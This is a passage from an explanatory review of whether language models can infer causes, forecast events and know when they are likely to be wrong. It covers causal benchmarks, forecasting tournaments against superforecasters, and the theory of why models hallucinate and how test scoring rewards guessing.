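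The researchers tested this with artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with random causal links. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the change that would most increase a target variable. The researchers trained a network to imitate records of the program's actions. In all the training systems, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. They then gave the network new systems in which D strongly influenced E. The network ran its own experiments, used the new link and came close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than strategies based on correlations did.

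The study also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Chinchilla could apply an experimental strategy to new cases when the prompt contained worked examples with explanations.

These results show that passive training can teach a system to find causes, but not that ordinary text teaches this well. The small network was trained on an unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations, and in the main experiment it simply changed every variable once, which a working scientist usually can't do.

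### The Richens–Everitt theorem

Richens and Everitt study what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions when its environment changes. The agent makes a decision and receives a payoff, and its regret is the difference between its expected payoff and the highest one possible. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and if the agent has no regret, the model is exact.

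Suppose a lawn is wet on 20% of mornings, and an agent bets each morning on whether it is wet. The agent learns that someone will soak the lawn overnight with probability p. The chance of a wet lawn is now p + 0.2(1 − p), which reaches one half at p = 0.375. A perfect agent switches its bet from dry to wet at that point, so an observer who sees the switch can calculate the original 20%. If the agent switches at about p = 0.17 when someone has turned the sprinkler on, the observer can also conclude that turning it on raises the chance of a wet lawn to 40%. The proof uses many combinations of changes like these.

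The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe, and under random mixtures of these interventions.
- The agent knows what has changed, but gets no new training.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the things that determine its payoff. For example, betting on the lawn doesn't make it wet. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would hold without this assumption.
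- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.

The theorem also allows for rare exceptions where the probabilities happen to hide a causal link.

This doesn't show that any particular language model has a causal model. Someone would first have to show that the language model meets the demanding condition about interventions. A high average score on a benchmark is not enough, because the benchmark covers few changes and the average can hide large failures under some of them. Richens and Everitt also point out that training can't produce an agent that meets the condition if the training data doesn't determine the causal structure. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that an agent can be optimal at getting immediate results without learning how its actions change the world.

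The theorem is more useful as a warning. A medical system whose decisions don't reflect an accurate causal model of disease and treatment will do badly under some change in treatment or patients, even if its record so far is excellent.

### Recalling known causes

Language models are good at naming the cause in familiar pairs. In the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, a standard dataset, the task is to say which of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. *CausalEval* (2024) reports results from a 2023 study by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 scored 81% with a basic prompt and GPT-4 scored 96% with a more detailed one. This beat statistical methods that work from measurements of the two quantities.

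The statistical methods and the language models solve somewhat different problems. The statistical methods analyse the numbers, while the language models use information from their training text about the things the numbers describe. That information is useful, but it doesn't help with a relationship that nobody has written about.

Models also seem to depend on subject knowledge more than people do. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compared model and human judgements about small causal systems. Claude and GPT-4o each had a fairly high correlation with people (0.63). But the models' judgements varied more than people's did when the subject changed and the causal structure stayed the same.

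### Applying a stated causal graph

CLadder, a 2023 test, is designed to measure causal reasoning separately from knowledge of causes. Each problem describes a small causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and ends with a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. A program generates the problems and calculates the answers.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested many models on them. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on superficial features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability was larger than the second. These are some of the scores:

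| System | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | – |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 95.2% on an original CLadder set whose causal links contradict common sense, so it can't have relied only on familiar causes.

But the random forest does no causal reasoning, and it beat every model that answered without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues think the language models most likely learned similar shortcuts from CLadder questions in their training data. When the researchers removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance.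 Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from almost always right to almost always wrong.

This makes CLadder scores poor evidence of causal reasoning, but shortcuts don't explain all the results. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 13 points, although its exposure to CLadder was the same with and without reasoning. On one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". A model that had learned CLadder's shortcuts should find these questions easy, and the random forest got all of them right, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 70%.

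The small effect of removing the graph is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Comparing the two probabilities is the correct way to find an action's effect if no common cause influences both the action and the outcome, and a careful person might assume there is none when the question doesn't mention one.

Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a test of counterfactuals with abstract variable names. Every GPT model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and GPT-4o scored 52.2%. The original study, *CounterBench* (2025), reported 75.8% for GPT-4o with a prompt that guided it through the steps. The prompt may therefore explain part of the failure, which weakens the evidence that skill on CLadder doesn't transfer. It is harder to see why asking for one-word answers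 would cause models that reason before answering to fail.

Training on causal problems can raise scores, too. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way did well on other causal tests, including CLadder. Clarke and colleagues object that the study didn't check whether the model had learned shortcuts.

Current reasoning models can usually answer questions about a stated causal graph in CLadder's format. It is much less clear how well they would do in other formats.

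### Inferring causes from correlations

Correlations can sometimes determine the direction of causation. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes both correlate with a house alarm going off, but not with each other. If nothing else is involved, both must set off the alarm. But suppose A, B and C all correlate, and the correlation between A and C disappears once B is known. We can't conclude that A causes B, because although A may cause B, which causes C, it's also possible that C causes B, which causes A, or that B causes both.

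*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of 207,972 problems that ask whether a causal conclusion follows from stated correlations among up to six variables. A conclusion counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations. The 17 models in the original study did little better than chance.

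Fewer than a fifth of the conclusions are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 81% of the time. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid conclusions that it finds. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, compared newer models with earlier results:

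| System | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 65 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 80 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 84 |

This is a large improvement, but the prompts for the newer models described a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. The version with four prompts also took the model through it one stage at a time. So the scores show that reasoning models can carry out a causal method fairly well when given one, but not that they can choose the right method themselves.

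Training a model on Corr2Cause problems without teaching it a general method works less well. A small language model trained this way scored 95, but only 55 when the researchers reworded the problems. A version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables.

### Choosing the experiments

These tests all give the model the evidence it needs, while newer ones make it gather the evidence itself. In *CausaLab* (2026), a model investigates an artificial crystal by choosing which properties to change. The test creates a new hidden causal system each time, so the answer can't be in the training data. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a limited budget for experiments and compares them with a standard algorithm. Some versions also give the models statistical tools, to test whether a lack of tools limits their performance.

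*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu and Peng, 2026) provides the most informative result. It gives models variables without meaningful names and has them plan a series of experiments, decide how much of their limited resources to use on each, deal with conflicting results and decide when to stop. Models did much better at drawing conclusions from well-chosen evidence than at finding causes through their own experiments. Liu and Peng traced 94.5% of the mistakes to how models designed the experiments rather than to what they inferred from them. Relaxing the resource limits did not reliably fix this.

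The 94.5% is a share of the mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often models fail. It also can't be compared with the 86% of errors that *CounterBench* attributed to the inference step, because models don't design experiments in that test. The result still matters for anyone who wants AI systems to do research, because a model may be able to interpret a well-designed trial but not to design one.

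### Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

In practice, people often ask for a causal conclusion when their evidence doesn't support one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that tests like CLadder don't cover this situation, because they provide the information needed for an answer and measure only whether the model uses it correctly. A model could do very well on such tests and still tell a company that its advertising raised sales when the company has only shown a correlation.

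*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) proposes that language models should help inspect data and explain a method's assumptions, but should not supply causal links themselves. This rule seems too strict for well-known causes, which models are good at recalling. It makes more sense for new questions, where a user can't easily tell whether a causal claim came from the data or from something similar in the training text.

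The kidney-stone table can serve as a simple check, but the original example is famous, so a model may just repeat that A is better. A user could keep the numbers, rename the treatments and vary the description of the study. If doctors chose treatments based on the condition in the first two rows, and nothing else affected both the choice and the outcome, the correct answer is A. If coin flips decided the treatments and those rows record a later effect of treatment, it is B. If the description leaves this information out, the correct answer is that the table doesn't settle the question.

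## Can language models forecast events?

Forecasting is an unusually clean test of inference about the world because a model's training data can't contain the result of next year's election, though it may contain the answer to the kidney-stone problem. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for people and AI systems, calls this kind of test "guaranteed leak-proof". Anyone can score a forecast by comparing the probability it gave with what happened.

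Forecasting also requires more than one kind of inference. To estimate how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter, a forecaster must find the relevant evidence, generalise from earlier quarters and judge whether anything has changed since.

### How the test can be spoiled

Researchers can rule out leaked answers only if a model makes its forecasts before the events happen, and waiting for events can take years. They therefore often use backtesting, asking the model about past events that it supposedly knows nothing about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can still reach the model.

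A model's training data may include events after the cutoff date its developer reports. OpenAI lists October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and a version from August 2024 answered that it had no record of Joe Biden meeting Xi Jinping in 2023. When researchers set the date to November 2023 in their instructions, the model gave the correct day of that month's meeting. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

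Search engines also leak information about later events, even with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to earlier months. One result dated January mentioned the prize. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, probably because today's search engine ranks old pages by what became important later.

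Some backtest questions can be answered without forecasting, just from the fact that their answers are already known. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in a 2025 backtest, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another needed no real forecasting for reasons like this.

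Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes these problems, but a model can still copy people's published forecasts. Many questions can also depend on the same event. Suppose 50 questions in a contest depend entirely on which of two parties wins an evenly matched election. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and receives a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.25. A gambler who gives 90% to everything that follows from one party's victory scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses, for an average of 0.41. The gambler is the worse forecaster but has an even chance of beating the honest one. With enough gamblers on both sides, one will almost certainly win the contest.

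### How a forecasting system works

A forecasting system answers questions such as whether a company will file to sell shares to the public by 15 March. It is usually an ordinary language model plus software that takes the model through a research routine.

1. The software searches the news and gives the model a summary, along with the exact wording of the question and today's date.
2. The model looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If 3 of 20 similar companies filed within such a period, it might start at 15%.
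3. It adjusts for what is different this time, such as a report that the company has hired banks, and writes down a probability.
4. The software repeats this several times and gets, say, 18%, 22%, 25%, 30% and 60%. The median is 25%, so the stray 60% has little effect.
5. Some systems then correct for past errors. If earlier forecasts of 25% came true only 20% of the time, the software can lower the answer to 20%.

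Metaculus runs simple bots that work roughly like this, without the last step. Their prompt tells the model to describe one scenario for "yes" and one for "no", and to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Other systems are more elaborate. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%.

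It isn't clear which parts of such a system matter most. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one of these systems, calls effective search arguably the most important component, although Metaculus found no clear winner among search providers. More reasoning seemed to help. When Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, all eight scored better at the higher setting. The surrounding software has also become more important. A simple Metaculus bot won the bot tournament in early 2025, but a year later the best of its simple bots finished 18th out of 173.

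### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models only on questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. It compares the models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

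Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and public data, such as share prices or counts of violent events. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Forecasters receive the market's probability as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

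The mix of questions is sometimes odd. Paleka and colleagues report that about half of a pool of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflict, and *AIA Forecaster* criticizes questions about chess players' ratings.

ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50.

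AI systems overtook the general public before they rivalled the superforecasters. In late 2024 the median member of the public ranked second, behind only the superforecasters, but a year later had fallen to 22nd. The superforecasters still led in April 2026, when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put them at 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system at 75.8. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI had the best overall result of any AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

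By August, Cassi's score on market questions was 76.6 and the superforecasters' was 75.6. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and their score fell from 80.3 because the question pool that sets the scale became harder.

The comparison's main weakness is that its human forecasts are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

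### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts every season. Ten of its best forecasters, the "Pros", answer about 100 questions that the bots also answer, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compares the combined forecast of the Pros with that of ten leading bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is

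100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

and a negative average means that the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average into the typical gap between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
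| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 0.3% lower |

In the second quarter of 2025, when the Pros gave 50% to the outcome that happened, the bots typically gave about 41%. By summer 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December, has the newest figures. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the teams are equal. For the spring season, the margin of error runs from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2.

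Individual Pros still do well against individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The choice of bots for a team also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, by his estimate, and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

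This is a weaker comparison than the one with the Pros, because Cup entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such contests to exhibition matches. The forecaster thinks that AI systems have poorer judgment than people but make up for it by doing far more research. For one Cup question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government PDFs.

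### What a difference in Brier score means

Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters is easier to picture as a difference in how often a forecaster is right. A calibrated forecaster who gives the same probability p to the likelier outcome of every question is right a fraction p of the time, and her expected Brier score is p × (1 − p). The last column of the table shows how often she would have to be right to get each score. The scores are for market questions and come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of ForecastBench data.

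| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score | Equivalent share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 | 50.0% |
| Simple models without the market price | 51.5 | 0.235 | 62.2% |
| Simple models with the market price | 68.1 | 0.102 | 88.5% |
| Repeats the market price it receives | 70.9 | 0.085 | 90.7% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 | 93.6% |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 | 94.2% |

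The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters amounts to about one extra correct answer in 170 questions, which is too small to notice when making a single decision.

A single surprise can also outweigh the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. Metaculus once asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros gave this a 78% chance and the bots gave it 20%. He didn't go, so the Pros' Brier score was 0.61 and the bots' was 0.04. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions on ForecastBench have outcomes so far. One miss like this among 57 questions changes an average by 0.010, which is twice the gap.

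### Why a good average can hide missed disasters

Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 monthly flood forecasts for various towns, and ten floods happen. The first always gives a 0% chance of a flood. She is completely wrong ten times and completely right 990 times, so her Brier score is 0.010, far better than any in the table. The second gives a 50% chance on 20 occasions, including all ten floods, and 0% on the rest, so his score is 0.005. Their scores differ by only about as much as Cassi's and the superforecasters' do, even though the first forecaster never warned of a flood and the second gave some warning of every one, with ten false alarms.

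Mixing rare events with ordinary questions makes this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have even odds and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the even-odds questions scores 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the average score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, and so appears to be better.

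The logarithmic score, which works like the training loss, penalizes confident misses much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration. Anyone who wants a system for early warnings should also check its record on rare events alone, though there may be too few of them to judge it.

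AI may be an area where good forecasters repeatedly miss large changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous mathematical problems, that year. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. One miss is weak evidence, but according to the same post, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. These misses would barely change a forecaster's average score over hundreds of questions about elections and oil prices.

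### Do the systems only repeat what people already think?

A language model could forecast well by finding out what people expect and repeating it. Those forecasts would still be useful, but they would be much weaker evidence that the model can make inferences about the world.

There is good evidence that many systems rely heavily on market forecasts. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. According to the system's own explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

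Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. Without the price, the simple models in the table did little better than a coin flip. They also lacked the search tools that better systems have, so this result mostly shows how much they needed outside information.

The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Both scored better on average than the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more recent than the price they had been given. If this holds up on more questions, copying the price they were given can't explain it. The superforecasters also used the price, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed "about right". Starting from other people's opinions is normal forecasting practice, so forecasters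 should be judged on whether they improve on those opinions.

In the early results of July 2026, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. This is evidence against the view that the systems only aggregate opinions. However, many of these questions can be answered well by looking up a data series and extending it, which software can do without much understanding of events. The Metaculus results are perhaps more persuasive, because the questions are more varied and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, though they may still find other people's opinions online.

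A system that makes money on a prediction market has either found wrong prices or been lucky. Hindustan Times reports that one developer at the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a list of the best returns always includes some lucky people. FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 over about three months.

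Evidence is scarcest for questions that nobody has forecast in public, such as whether a particular company will finish a project on time. Good Judgment says it has not found language models to match superforecasters in its client work, but it describes the sample as small.

### Questions the tournaments leave out

Decision-makers often want a conditional forecast, such as the probability of a recession if a certain party wins the election. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. A new test is under way.

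Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead in the same way as the kidney-stone totals. A bad economy might lead voters to elect the opposition and also persist after the election. A recession would then be more likely if the opposition won, even if its policies did no harm. Nobody can rerun a real election to check, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

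Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and most of the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes had short horizons. The forecast about colds can't be scored until 2040, when the system that made it will no longer be in use.

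## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Forecasting systems attach a probability to every answer, but chatbots usually answer factual questions without one. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

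A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. No model will know every birthday, so it would help if users could at least tell when a model is guessing.

### Ways to measure confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token such as "B". In ordinary text, a low probability may only mean that the answer can be worded in many ways.

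Reasoning models add another problem, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. If a chain of thought ends with "so the answer must be B", the model will assign "B" a probability close to 1, even if half of its attempts at the question would have ended in C. The probability then mostly measures whether the answer matches the reasoning.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and any kind of question, but the model samples the percentage as text, just as it does its answer. It may write "95%" because confident answers are common in its training data, or because the people who rated its answers preferred confident ones. An honest figure can also sound odd, since hardly anyone would say they are 1/365 certain of a date.

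A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave are a clear sign of guessing. But a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so it must have given one of those wrong answers at least five times. Agreement is also uninformative if the software always picks the most probable token, because every answer will then be the same.

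A model's activations also contain some information about whether an answer is correct, which researchers with access to them can use. As with the Othello board, finding this information doesn't show that the model uses it. A model could state an answer with full confidence even when its activations contain signs that the answer is doubtful.

### What post-training did to GPT-4's calibration

In 2023, OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. The model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

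The difference makes sense given what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards real frequencies, which tends to remove overconfidence.

Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers improves a model's answers, but its token probabilities no longer show how uncertain those answers are. Suppose that on many similar questions, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. A model that picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always picks A will be right 60% of the time. The training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

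People often cite the GPT-4 result as a reason for optimism about pretrained models, but it is old and covers the easiest case, multiple-choice questions with four options. Even if a model's probabilities closely match its accuracy on those questions, that doesn't show it could judge how confident to be in a paragraph of text.

### Why a pretrained model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining causes some hallucination even if every sentence in the training data is true. They reason that writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid. For example, if nothing in the training data helps distinguish true birthdays from false ones, a model that writes people's birthdays will get some wrong.

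To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

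error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test mislabelled) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much of the training distribution and how much of the model's output lie above the 1/|E| threshold.

The proof has two cases. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write the error. If it labels a valid statement as an error, some true text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must produce text from below the threshold as often as true text falls there. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because the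 mislabelled share of each half of the test has only half the weight in the overall error rate.

For a person whose birthday the model has no way to know, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A calibrated model can only give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, including the correct one, which makes up half the test. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a model that picks dates at random is wrong.

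Spelling is different because it has patterns that a model can learn. A model that can easily recognise misspelled words has a low minimum error rate on spelling, and in practice models rarely misspell words.

### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays a model can't know. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are for people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will be about someone new. So if people ask about each person's birthday at the same rate as it appears in the training data, about 20% of questions will be about someone whose birthday the model never saw. A pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

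The number of birthdays that appear once in the training data indicates how many others never appeared. The model isn't necessarily wrong about those that appear once, since it may have memorised them.

The theorem's guaranteed minimum error rate is the once-seen share minus some corrections, which can be large for small datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model and a once-seen share of 20%, the minimum is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the once-seen share, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

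Birthdays are convenient for the mathematics, but dissertation titles and details of obscure court cases are similar kinds of facts, which may help explain why models have invented legal citations.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem about birthdays limits what a model can recall but has little bearing on what it can infer, because it applies to arbitrary facts, where knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others. Many mistakes aren't about facts of this kind. The number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", for example, follows from the spelling, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got it right by writing out the letters one at a time. DeepSeek-V3 probably had difficulty partly because a model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of as letters.

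The proofs also assume that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions users ask resemble those in training. These assumptions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect that dropping them would usually make hallucination more common. For example, real training data contains conspiracy theories, which a pretrained model can repeat.

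Kalai and Vempala first proved a bound based on once-seen facts in an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). As *Innovation* (2026) points out, their framework doesn't define truth separately from the source of the documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct conclusion it drew by combining two articles. The 2025 version avoids this problem because it allows any set of statements to count as errors.

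### A model can decline to answer

Despite the theorem, a model doesn't have to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models with no further training. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and respond "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

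The theorem that a calibrated model must hallucinate gives no reason to think that accurate stated confidence requires hallucination, because "calibrated" in the theorem means that the model's output matches the training distribution in a particular way. Suppose people in the training data rarely write "I don't know" about birthdays. A model that writes it whenever it hasn't seen the birthday imitates that text poorly, so δ, which measures the mismatch, is large, and the theorem no longer implies that the model must make errors. The model's stated confidence can still be perfectly accurate.

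A model that always declines to answer makes no errors, but it is useless. To be useful, a model must answer the questions it would get right and decline the others, so it needs some way to tell them apart.

Search tools can reduce the problem by supplying rare facts, but when a search finds nothing, the model still has to either guess or decline to answer. Search also may not help with mistakes like the miscounted Ds.

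### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing correctly on each of the others. If it declines to answer when unsure, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 70 and makes about 30 errors, so it would rank higher by score despite the errors.

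Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the nine, but its organisers also ask models for their confidence and publish the results.

The proposed solution is to make errors cost points and to state the cost in the instructions. For a chosen threshold *t* between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect a score of

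p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering raises the expected score only if the model's probability of being right is above the threshold. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) In the example above, a penalty of 3 points would lower the guesser's score from 70 to −20, while the model that declines would still have 60.

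Some human exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, work in a similar way. Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone playing a quiz may want a guess even when the model's confidence is low, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want an answer only when its confidence is very high. Researchers can repeat the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for errors rises. At t = 0.9, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right.

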